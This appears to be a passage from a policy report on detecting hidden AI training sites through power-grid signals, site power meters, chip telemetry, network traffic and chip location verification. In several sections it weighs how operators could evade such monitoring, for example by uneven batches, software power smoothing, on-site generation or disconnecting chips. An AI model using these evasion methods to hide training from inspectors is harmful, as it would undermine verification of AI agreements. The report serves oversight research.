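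A load that builds up slowly and then stays constant sends out no wave, whatever the size of the grid. A site that runs in bursts could therefore give searchers more to detect than one that runs continuously.

### Tracing a repeated swing

A machine whose power keeps rising and falling can make a whole grid oscillate at the same rate. Engineers call this a forced oscillation. In January 2019, the output of a faulty power plant in Florida swung by about 200 megawatts every four seconds, and instruments as far away as New England recorded the oscillation.

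Engineers can trace a grid oscillation to its source by following its energy. The source feeds this energy into the grid, so they measure the direction of flow on one transmission line after another and trace it back. This is more reliable than looking for the place with the largest swing, because a distant part of the grid may resonate and swing harder. The method requires measuring the current in each line as well as the voltage. A recorder in a wall socket cannot measure that current, and the instruments that can belong to the utilities.

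Training could in principle cause such oscillations, because the site's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Alalem Albustami and colleagues note that researchers have linked variations in computing demand to wide-area oscillations. Repetition also helps the searcher, because averaging over many cycles reduces random noise.

If an owner splits one training run between several sites, their loads may rise and fall together. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, tried to detect this with the once-a-second power readings that control rooms already collect. Their index measures how much of the variation at several substations follows a single shared pattern. If every pair of *N* substations has the same correlation ρ, then

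index = [1 + (N − 1) × ρ] ÷ N.

For three substations, the index is 0.33 when their loads vary independently and 1 when they move exactly together.

The team tested the method on a simulated grid with three data centres of 200 to 250 megawatts each. The index was about 0.52 even when the training loads were not synchronised, because the cooling systems cycled together. The detector flagged 52 per cent of the time windows in which the loads were synchronised and 20.8 per cent of those in which they were not. Since most windows were unsynchronised, that amounts to about 53 correct flags and 139 false ones. It missed eight of the 13 synchronised episodes, all of them between three and eight seconds long.

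The team tested the method in an 800-second simulation and identified the "true" episodes from correlations in the same data, so the results provide little evidence of how it would perform on a real grid. The method also ranks only substations that are already being monitored. It might help a utility confirm that suspect sites are working together, but it would not find an unknown site.

### Who controls the meters

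The more precise methods all require the host country's help, because its utilities hold the billing records, line-loss data and current measurements. A government that is hiding a site can withhold or falsify these. HF/DF operators never faced this problem, because Allied aerials could receive a U-boat's signal without Germany's cooperation. Grid frequency is the least precise of the electrical signals discussed here, and the only one that an outsider could record with similar ease.

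National statistics would not replace the missing records. A country that generates 100 gigawatts and loses 5 per cent in its wires has 5,000 megawatts of losses, so changing the loss estimate by a quarter of a percentage point would be enough to hide two 100,000-H100 sites. Intelligence agencies might obtain a utility's internal data through hacking or an informant, which would make screening useful again.

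Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips and their supply chain than rely on finding secret data centres, partly because developers may be able to combine many smaller sites into one large training run. Their example of a small-to-medium site has 5,000 chips. If those were H100s, each site would draw 6.5 megawatts, which is far too little for the frequency methods to detect and less than many factories use.

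### A site with its own power

An owner can avoid the utility by generating electricity on site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a relatively easy way to escape power monitoring at any scale. They add that policies encouraging data centres to supply their own electricity could make such sites look normal.

The generators would give searchers other signs to look for. At 40 per cent efficiency, a site that needs 13 megawatts of electricity has to burn fuel at a rate of 32.5 megawatts. That is about 78,000 litres of diesel a day, or two to three road tankers. A 130-megawatt site would need about 26 tankers a day, which would be hard to hide from satellites or neighbours. A gas pipeline attracts less attention, but somebody has to build it and the supplier has to account for the gas.

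Burning fuel also adds heat. The 13-megawatt site would release about 19.5 megawatts of heat from its generators on top of the 13 from its computers, so its heat output would be two and a half times that of a site on the grid. Much of the extra heat would leave through exhaust stacks, which are far hotter than chillers and therefore easier for a thermal camera to detect. The generators may also be visible from the air, as xAI's gas turbines were in Memphis.

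Solar panels need no fuel deliveries, but they produce only about a fifth of their rated power on average. A 13-megawatt site would need roughly 65 megawatts of panels, covering about a square kilometre, and large batteries for the night.

A site beside an existing power station would be harder to notice. For example, it could take electricity from a hydroelectric dam before it reached the public grid, with no fuel deliveries and no new exhaust. The dam would send less electricity to the grid than expected from the flow of water through it. To detect the gap, searchers would need to know both figures to within 13 megawatts, and the dam's owner would control both measurements.

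## Can a power meter tell training from other computing?

A power meter at a known site can probably distinguish large-scale training from most other computing, because training on thousands of chips makes the site's power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm. In simulations, two readings a second are enough to tell them apart, and an operator can hide the rhythm only by wasting a lot of computing. But no one has tested the method at a real AI data centre, and some operators already smooth out the rhythm to protect the grid.

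The meter has to be close to the site. If the power of a 13-megawatt site fell by 30 per cent in each cycle, it would swing by about 4 megawatts, far less than the published methods for grid-wide sensors need. A meter can therefore help identify a building only after searchers have found it.

### Why training has a rhythm

Large-scale training is usually synchronous. Each chip calculates how the model's parameters should change based on its own share of the data. All the chips then exchange results, because none can start the next step without the combined adjustment. Calculating takes much more power than exchanging results, and because the chips switch between the two together, the swings in their power draw add up instead of averaging out. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 chips might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating.

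The drop in power is smaller if the chips keep computing during part of the exchange. In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu (2025) put the drop at about 30 per cent on average. They model a cycle of about one second, in which computing takes up 55 to 80 per cent of the time. They took these values from published studies of chips and from grid monitoring reports, because no measurements from the newest data centres were public.

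Better evidence that the rhythm reaches the grid comes from the Virginia utility Dominion. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* reports that, in a year of Dominion's high-speed recordings, data-centre load rose and fell about once every 2.5 seconds. Engineers at first mistook the swings for grid instability.

Running a finished model for users, called inference, has no such shared rhythm. Requests arrive at random, and the software adds new ones and removes completed ones at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) says that inference does not create electrical patterns like those of training.

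### Following a rhythm that wanders

A steady rhythm appears as a narrow peak in a spectrum, which shows how much of the variation in power occurs at each frequency. But the rhythm of real training is not perfectly steady. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip or congested cable can slow the whole run for seconds to hours. The peak then moves, and a test for a fixed frequency misses it.

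In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) borrowed a method used in passive sonar to follow a tone as its pitch changes. They tested it on a simulated data centre where one large training run used 90 per cent of the computing power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which adapt existing models, shared the rest. For comparison, they simulated the same data centre with inference, its declared work, in place of the large run. The small jobs ran in both simulations, so the method had to pick out one strong rhythm among several faint ones.

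They also made the simulated inference noisy. Its power draw varies more than that of training at the frequencies of interest, but the variation is spread across those frequencies instead of concentrated at one.

Their program, called a tracker, examines five minutes of readings at a time. It cuts them into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds and calculates a spectrum for each. It keeps only the part between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz, or cycles per second, which it divides into 23 frequencies 1/16 hertz apart. For every frequency in every piece, it then calculates a contrast

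L = ln (power at that frequency ÷ median power across the band).

A frequency with the median power has a contrast of 0, and one with ten times that power has a contrast of 2.3. Comparing each frequency with its neighbours in the same piece keeps a general rise in load from looking like a rhythm.

Finally, the tracker looks for the best path through the 36 pieces, choosing one frequency in each. The score of a path is

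V = [sum of L along the path − λ × number of frequency steps moved] ÷ number of pieces.

The sum is large if the path stays on strong frequencies. The second term lowers the score by λ = 1 for each step of 1/16 hertz that the path moves. Without this penalty, the tracker could get a high score from noise by picking the strongest frequency in each piece. Dividing by the number of pieces makes recordings of different lengths comparable.

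For example, a path with ten times the median power in every piece and ten steps of movement would score 2.3 − 10/36, or about 2.0. The alarm threshold was about 0.91, and a sample recording of inference scored 0.73. The tracker avoids trying all 23^36 possible paths by keeping only the best path so far to each frequency at each piece, a shortcut called the Viterbi algorithm.

With the threshold set so that 1 per cent of inference recordings raised a false alarm, the tracker detected every training run whose rhythm wandered moderately and 96 per cent of those whose rhythm wandered most. A conventional test detected 98 per cent of runs with a perfectly steady rhythm but only 23 per cent of those with a moderately wandering one. Each figure comes from 200 recordings of training and 200 of inference, so the 1 per cent false-alarm rate is a rough estimate based on two recordings.

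The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 32 per cent with one-second averages, because the high and low parts of a one-second cycle cancel out. It fell to 33 per cent with one reading a second, so the readings that control rooms usually collect are too slow, and most billing meters are slower still. A meter that filters out fast changes before taking a reading would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band.

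### What hiding the rhythm costs

Kimpson and colleagues then assumed an operator who knows how the tracker works and tries to defeat it. They simulated eight kinds of disguise at a total of 46 settings, and the tracker still detected at least 95 per cent of five-minute windows at 43 of them. Adding irregular pauses between steps hid at most 24 per cent of windows, and the setting that hid that many made training take about two and a half times as long.

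The only method that hid most of the windows was making the amount of work in each step extremely uneven. One version hid 55 per cent and a stronger version hid 73 per cent. Neither slowed the chips, but both made the model learn less from the same data. This is because some steps processed very large batches of examples, and beyond a certain point more examples barely improve the adjustment to the model.

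The team measured this penalty by training a small language model with 30 million parameters. To reach the same performance, training needed 93 per cent more computing with the stronger disguise, or 81 per cent more after retuning, and 267 per cent more with the weaker one. A 93 per cent penalty would lengthen a run of 10^26 operations on 10,000 H100s from nine and a half months to about 18, giving investigators nearly twice as long to find the site. But the penalty may be different for leading models, which are thousands of times larger than the one tested.

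### Adding up many windows

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a disguise that hides training in most of them still leaves some exposed. But investigators cannot act on the first alarm, because at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a site doing no training would set off about three a day.

Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows in a way that resembles a series of bets. They compare each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated windows without the large training run and calculate

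p = (1 + number of those windows that score at least as high) ÷ 5,001

e = 1 ÷ (2 × √p).

An unusually high score gives a small p and a large e. For example, e is 5 if only 1 per cent of the innocent windows score as high, and about 0.7 if half of them do. The investigator multiplies the values of e from successive windows and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000.

For an innocent site, e averages 1, so the expected value of the product stays constant over time. The chance that the product ever grows a thousandfold is at most one in a thousand, however long the investigator watches. In 2,000 simulated days without the large run, the method raised three false alarms (0.15 per cent), close to the intended 0.1 per cent.

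| Time watched | Runs caught, weaker disguise | Runs caught, stronger disguise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

Watching for longer would not catch most of the remaining 13 per cent. A typical innocent-looking window shrinks the product by about 18 per cent, while the most suspicious score possible multiplies it by 35, so the product tends to grow only if at least about one window in 20 is that suspicious. In 25 of the 200 runs with the stronger disguise, the product did not grow on average.

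Those runs had rhythms in a particular range of frequencies. The 87 per cent is an average over rhythms chosen at random, so an operator who knew how the tracker worked and could choose the rhythm might evade it more often. The false-alarm guarantee also assumes that innocent windows are independent of one another, which would not hold if machinery produced the same frequency for weeks.

### Sensors closer to the chips

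A sensor on a single chip can pick up much more detail than a meter on the whole site's supply, but someone has to be allowed into the site to install it. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and read the current 10 million times a second. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy, using five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work.

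The clearest sign of training was a dip in current when the chip updated the model's weights. Memory speed limits this step, so the processor does less work. Inference has no such step. Four methods of disguising training slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. The method that was hardest to detect updated only a small part of the model and mixed those updates with inference. A classifier trained without examples of this disguise detected it 48 to 88 per cent of the time, and adding a test for the dip in current raised that to at least 98 per cent.

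Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, to detect training. Their classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate across nine chip models with one set of readings a second. It could work at a slower rate than the site meter needs because it had eight other signals besides power. Over five rounds, the researchers invented disguises and retrained the classifier to recognise them. It detected 43 to 87 per cent of training hidden by the hardest new disguises, which were designed by someone who had seen the previous classifier. It recognised at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training spread over several chips, which is closer to how a large run works.

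These readings pass through software the operator controls, so the operator could replay old readings from permitted work. The method therefore depends on tamper-resistant chips. An inspector's own clamp avoids that problem.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a study for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, suggests that a classifier does not need examples of every model. Its classifier was trained only on power readings from Llama training runs, but it also recognised training runs of Qwen, another model family. It placed inference and the training of an image-recognition model much further from the Llama runs, but BERT, an older type of language model, fell near the boundary.

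Inspectors could also learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. In the test closest to the U-boats' short signals, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, inside declared inference. With the sensor already attached to the right cable, the detector caught all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds. In 47 cases, though, the alarm was already on when the episode began. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

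| Study | Position of the sensor | Readings per second | Training without disguise | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Supply to the whole site (simulated) | 2 or more | At least 96% of windows detected | 27% of windows detected; 87% of runs caught in a day |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power cable of one chip | 10 million | 97% accuracy, including other work | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with the added test |
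| Kimpson | Power cable of one chip | 200,000 | At least 99.9% of windows detected | At least 99.9% of windows detected |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Inside the chip | 1 | 98.2% accuracy, including other work | 43–87% detected |

Kimpson's near-perfect result in the table came from a single small model, and he did not test the disguise that had caused problems in the other two studies of real chips, so it does not show that his method is the best. His detector also depends on honest recordings of the permitted work. When he added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, it missed the best-hidden run completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The detector was also in alarm almost all the time during non-AI computing, so an alarm means only that the work was not on the declared list. An undeclared site has no such list, so inspectors could not use this method until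 they had taken control of the building.

Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, note that the energy used per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. In their worst case, based on measurements of Nvidia A100 chips, a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of what the machine could do in its declared format, because the hidden work could use a faster one. This figure fell to 5.9 per cent if inspectors could rerun the declared work and impose other restrictions. A meter might therefore show that a site is training a model without showing whether the run has passed a legal limit such as 10^26 operations.

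### Innocent rhythms and training without one

The tracker detects a regular rhythm whatever causes it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that were not real training, including a non-AI program with a similar cycle, inference requests arriving in regular waves, and a power controller that kept overshooting and correcting itself. Three classifiers labelled at least 97 per cent of the recordings of each load as training. An investigator who found a rhythm in a factory's power supply would have to rule out the factory's own machines before attributing it to AI chips.

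Controllers inside the chips are less of a problem at a large site. The team found that a single A100's power controller produced its own rhythm, at 0.31 to 0.45 hertz. Controllers on different chips are not synchronized, so across 10,000 chips their combined swing would be only about 100 times that of one chip, while the swing from synchronous training would be 10,000 times that of one chip. Physicists searching for gravitational waves keep lists of the frequencies their instruments produce, and inspectors could do the same for each site. However, an operator who knew the list could train at one of the listed frequencies.

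The simulation may overstate how well a power meter can tell training from inference. Its model of training rests on published measurements, but the team devised the model of inference and has not checked it against real recordings. A test on a single chip cannot resolve this, because the chip has no others to wait for. On one A100, the training rhythm changed the power by only about 0.4 per cent.

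Real rhythms can also be slower than the simulated ones. According to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), measured power swings have periods from one second to tens of seconds. In a recording that Jensen and colleagues used, the largest dips came every 22 seconds, so the tracker's 16-second pieces would be too short to contain a full cycle. Longer pieces would solve this but make the tracker slower to follow changes in the rhythm.

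In some training, the chips do not wait for each other, so they have no common rhythm. The tracker was not designed for such training. The team simulated one such run, with a rhythm that drifted and slipped, and the three classifiers recognised between 47 and 100 per cent of its recordings as training. One simulated run is too little evidence to say how well a meter would detect this kind of training in general.

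### Smoothing for the grid's sake

The American utility Southern Company limits rapid swings in a site's power to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz to guard against grid oscillations, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* A 130-megawatt site whose power dipped by 30 per cent once a second would swing by 39 megawatts and exceed the limit. A 13-megawatt site with the same pattern would swing by about 4 megawatts, so it could comply without smoothing its power use.

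A battery can remove the rhythm by charging while the chips communicate and discharging while they compute. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype that sits beside a rack of chips and spreads an abrupt 80 per cent drop in power over tens of seconds. If the 130-megawatt site computed for two-thirds of each one-second cycle, its batteries would need to store only about 2.4 kilowatt-hours at a time, less than many household batteries hold. But they would have to absorb it at about 26 megawatts and repeat the cycle 2.6 million times a month. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* says that the smoothing equipment built into some Nvidia racks lasts only one to two years.

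A meter may still be able to detect training when a data center uses batteries. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that inspectors could put the meter on the chips' side of the battery, where the rhythm of the training is still visible, or measure the battery itself, since it has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are in the racks, as in the prototype, the meter has to be there too.

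Software smoothing is harder to get around because it makes the chips themselves draw steady power, so a meter can't detect the training pulses from any position on the supply. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), by the operator of such a cluster, describes a program that gives the chips meaningless calculations whenever the real work pauses. The program removed the pulses from the cluster's power curve and slowed the training by less than 3 per cent. That overhead is far lower than Kimpson and colleagues estimated for the disguises they studied.

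The tracker might still detect the faint variation that remains. In the simulations it detected every run in which the operator raised the power during the quiet phases, but the team had no recordings from a cluster with this software. Raising the power also uses more electricity, about 11 per cent more if the power would otherwise fall by 30 per cent for a third of the time. At a 13-megawatt site, that would add more than a megawatt to the load in the utility's records.

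As more operators smooth their loads to protect the grid, a steady power draw will become weaker evidence that a building is not training a model. Inspectors at a declared site could insist on a sensor at the chips, where the brief dip in power during each model update may still be measurable. To install one at an undeclared site, they would first need to get into the building.

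## Can data traffic or chip responses give a site away?

Data traffic is unlikely to reveal an undeclared site that trains a model in one building, because almost none of the traffic has to leave the building. Traffic is more revealing when an owner splits a run between sites, but newer training methods have reduced it enough that ordinary business transfers could mask it. A chip's response time to a signal can also reveal its rough location, but only if the owner lets it respond.

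### What has to leave the building

In a typical H100 cluster, each chip has its own network connection of about 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s), so 10,000 chips can send each other up to 4 million Gb/s. That traffic stays inside the building. The owner needs only the training data from outside. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. At four bytes each, they would take up 60 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives, and the finished model is even smaller.

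A site with no outside connection could therefore complete a training run. It would still need power and give off heat, but someone monitoring internet traffic would have nothing to detect.

An owner might still split a run, because smaller sites are harder to recognise by their cooling equipment. The sites then have to combine what they learn. For a model with 10^12 parameters, stored at two bytes each, one full exchange takes

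10^12 × 2 bytes = 2 TB = 16 terabits

in each direction between two sites. How much capacity the link needs depends on how often they exchange results and how coarsely they round the numbers.

| Time between exchanges | Average rate at 16 bits per parameter | Average rate at 4 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 16,000 Gb/s | 4,000 Gb/s |
| 500 seconds | 32 Gb/s | 8 Gb/s |
| 1 hour | 4.4 Gb/s | 1.1 Gb/s |
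| 1 day | 0.19 Gb/s | 0.05 Gb/s |

Ordinary synchronous training exchanges results at every step, so with one-second steps it would need the 16,000 Gb/s in the first row. That is close to the peak traffic of DE-CIX Frankfurt, one of the world's largest internet exchanges. A modern pair of optical fibres can carry about that much, so an owner could use a private cable, but would have to lay or lease it and install specialised equipment. Exchanging results hourly would take less than the capacity of a single 10 Gb/s business line.

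### Training with fewer exchanges

The best-known way to exchange results less often is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Every site starts with the same copy of the model, θ, and trains it alone on its own share of the data for several hundred steps. The copies drift apart, and site *k* ends up with θₖ. The *K* sites then share only how far each copy has moved and calculate

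average change = [(θ₁ − θ) + (θ₂ − θ) + … + (θ_K − θ)] ÷ K.

They apply this average to the original copy, adding some momentum from earlier rounds, and all restart from the result. This works because the total change over 500 steps carries much of the information that 500 separate exchanges would have. But the further the copies drift apart, the more their changes conflict, and averaging cancels some of the progress.

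Douillard and colleagues matched the quality of synchronous training with 500 times less communication, using eight groups of chips that exchanged results every 500 steps. Their models had at most 400 million parameters. In 2025 the same group published Streaming DiLoCo, which sends the model in pieces while the chips continue to compute, and rounds each number to four bits. A companion study found that DiLoCo's performance remained predictable as models grew to 10 billion parameters. Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) lets some sites keep training when others fail or fall behind. Google DeepMind used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s.

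Waiting for data also slows training. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, across three continents in 2024, and its chips were busy 83 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on how far apart they were. At 83 per cent, a run that would otherwise take nine and a half months on 10,000 H100s would take a little over 11. That penalty is much smaller than the penalty from most of the disguises researchers have tried against power meters.

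The public runs are still far smaller than the leading companies' own. Training compute is commonly estimated at six operations per parameter per token. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, was trained on a trillion tokens, so it took about 6 × 10^22 operations. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over the ordinary internet and released in 2026, was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It took roughly 5 × 10^23 operations, a two-hundredth of 10^26. The volunteers were limited by how many chips they could gather, so the gap doesn't show that the method fails at larger sizes. But any estimate of the penalty for a run of 10^26 operations is an extrapolation.

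Memory limits how small the sites can be. In DiLoCo, each site holds a full copy of the model and the data needed to update it, which together usually take about 16 bytes per parameter. A model with 10^12 parameters therefore needs 16 TB at each site, the combined memory of 200 H100s. Such a site would draw about 260 kilowatts, far less than a data centre that analysts can expect to recognise from above.

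Some kinds of training are even easier to split up. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at practice problems and learns from the ones that succeed. Distant chips can make the attempts and send back only the text, which is tiny compared with the model, though they still have to download the updated model occasionally. Prime Intellect trained the 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025.

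### The closest counterpart to a short signal

Traffic between sites is the AI emission most like a U-boat's radio message because it carries information, which an owner can compress or delay. Rounding each parameter to four bits shortens the transmission, as German code books shortened radio messages. Heat and electricity use follow from the arithmetic, which an owner can postpone but not avoid.

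An exchange can also be brief. A 100 Gb/s line can send 2 TB in 160 seconds and could then be silent for the rest of the hour. A network operator who logs all traffic would still record the burst, just as continuous recording captured Soviet submarines' short transmissions. The owner would hide the exchange better by spreading the data out until the flow looks like other users' traffic.

Radio waves spread in all directions, so Allied stations could receive a U-boat's signal from across an ocean. But light in a fibre reaches only the equipment on that cable, so an observer needs access to the cable or to the records of a company that runs it.

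### What an observer could learn from encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the content of a transfer but not its size, its timing or the network addresses involved. Internet providers, exchanges and cable operators routinely keep this information in flow records. Many log only a small sample of the packets into which computers divide data, but a large transfer still shows up. Sending 2 TB takes about 1.3 billion packets of the usual size, so a provider that logs one in 10,000 would record about 130,000.

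A traffic record gives an observer more information than a single radio bearing did, because it contains the network addresses of both ends of the connection. However, an address usually identifies an organisation or a provider, not a building, and traffic that passes through an intermediary shows the intermediary's address. If the sites rent a private circuit, the carrier may be the only outside party that knows where it ends.

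The host government controls much of this information, as it does electricity records. Foreign intelligence agencies have better access to international cables. In 2013 *The Guardian* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the British agency GCHQ stored the content of traffic from transatlantic cables for three days and its metadata for 30. Thirty days of metadata would be enough to look back for hundreds of hourly exchanges. But two sites in the same country can exchange data without using an international cable.

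An observer with the records would still have to tell training from other bulk transfers. A flow of 4.4 Gb/s is about what 900 people use to watch high-definition video. Companies send similar amounts when they back up files, copy databases between cities or stock video servers, as do laboratories when they share measurements. Declared AI companies also train across sites, which makes an unregistered site harder to pick out. Google, for example, has said it trained Gemini Ultra in several data centres.

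The original DiLoCo might stand out because the sites send each other equal amounts of data at regular intervals, whereas a backup goes mostly one way. Streaming DiLoCo weakens that clue by spreading each exchange over time. An observer would then see a fairly steady flow in both directions, which two copies of a busy database also produce.

The best-known tests of recognising encrypted traffic concern activities other than AI training. *Whisper Leak* (2025), a Microsoft study, showed that an eavesdropper could often tell from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets alone whether someone was asking a chatbot about a chosen topic. This makes it plausible that a training run also has a recognisable pattern, which it would repeat for weeks. However, the chatbot users were not trying to disguise their traffic, whereas the owner of a secret run controls both ends of the connection and can change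 the pattern.

Traffic is much more useful at a declared site, where inspectors can control it. Restricting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, is simpler than using the copying devices that Baker and colleagues discuss. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but an outside line just big enough for the text that users send and receive.

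Low-communication training makes that bandwidth limit harder to set, but inference still needs much less bandwidth than training. If 128 chips produced 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, they would need about 3 megabits per second. Under a limit of 10 megabits per second, a single 2 TB training exchange would take more than 18 days. Compression to four bits would cut that to four and a half days, still far longer than the gaps between exchanges in the published runs.

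### Locating a chip by its response time

A more direct approach is to query the chips themselves. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method with the help of Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends a signal to a chip. The chip replies with a digital signature that proves its identity, and the server measures how long the reply took.

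Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in ordinary fibre. The signal has to go there and back, so a round trip of *T* milliseconds means that the distance is at most

d = 200 × T ÷ 2 kilometres.

A reply after 1 millisecond puts the chip within 100 kilometres of the server. The strictest calculation uses the speed of light in air, in case part of the route is a radio link, and gives 150 kilometres. Each additional landmark server adds another circle to the map, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. HF/DF stations instead located a U-boat by finding where lines of direction crossed, and they needed no reply from it.

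Anything that slows the reply, such as a winding cable or a busy router, makes the chip seem further away, never closer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away. Suppose a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur might be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. A landmark in Kuala Lumpur could not get a reply from Shenzhen in less than 25 milliseconds, so a 2-millisecond reply would rule Shenzhen out. But a 30-millisecond reply could come from Shenzhen or from a congested network in Malaysia, and someone would have to visit the site to find out which.

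Satellite navigation would be more precise, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that satellite signals often cannot get through data centre walls and are too easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that regulators could use location data to find stolen or missing chips and to decide where to investigate.

Estimates of the precision differ. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for a law on chip tracking, puts it at about 50 miles (80 kilometres). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a figure of about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. A circle with a 20-mile radius covers about 3,200 square kilometres, an area the thermal satellite HotSat-1 could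 have photographed in a day of clear weather. The circle is too large to distinguish neighbouring data centres, but easily small enough to distinguish countries that are far apart.

The system would be cheap for a government. According to Transformer, IAPS estimates that it needs 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration with H100s used servers rented from Google, so some landmarks may not need new equipment.

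In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compare the main tracking options by their accuracy and by how well inspectors could verify, secure and repeat them. They prefer a central system of timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up leads. They want a certified third party to run the servers and one organisation to know where every chip should be, even after it changes hands. They also think the method's "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention in the debate.

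### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own system

The United States may soon require some form of chip tracking because of smuggling to China, not because of an agreement to limit training. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for 45 sites with 10,000 chips each.

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026. wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* lists the vote as 42 to none, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. The act was still not law by early December 2026. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed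 on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

According to Faisal, the Act would require the Commerce Department to set rules for tracking exported AI chips, either by location or by inventory checks. It would not necessarily introduce timed signals. The draft also allows facility inspections or statements by the companies themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An owner's statement would add little in a search for owners who lie.

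The chip industry disputes that tracking is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says staff at Nvidia, an association member, told him privately that they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm the account to reporters.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. It gave no start date. The tool lets these companies confirm the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool uses server data and response times.

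Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 chips, which is some evidence against the claim in a Tech Policy Press opinion article that real-time tracking "is simply not feasible at scale". But even if each chip counts as two or three H100s, that is only about 1 per cent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had counted by mid-2026. Voltgrid News also reports that the signed replies work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which are newer than the H100.

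The same Tech Policy Press article makes a better point, that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in a permitted building may be used by a customer in a forbidden country. This matters less in a search for undeclared sites, because investigators don't yet know the location.

### Chips that do not answer

Response times can locate a chip only if it replies using its own key. Scher and Thiergart identify the key as the main security problem, because someone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. The chip's hardware has to resist extraction, and they are concerned with attacks by states, which can spend far more than smugglers can.

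A state could evade location checks by disconnecting the chips, without having to break the key. A training run in one building needs no outside connection, so the landmark servers could not reach the chips. The servers also could not locate chips from makers that do not take part, such as Huawei, or older chips that lack the software.

In this respect the method resembles the identification equipment on Allied aircraft more than HF/DF. That equipment sent a coded reply to signals from friendly radar. A correct reply showed that an aircraft was probably friendly, but a silent aircraft could be an enemy or a friendly one with broken equipment.

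If someone keeps a register of chips, a chip that stops replying still gives investigators a lead. They can look up its owner and last known location, and ask to see the chip. It would be hard to explain why ten thousand of one customer's chips stopped replying in the same week.

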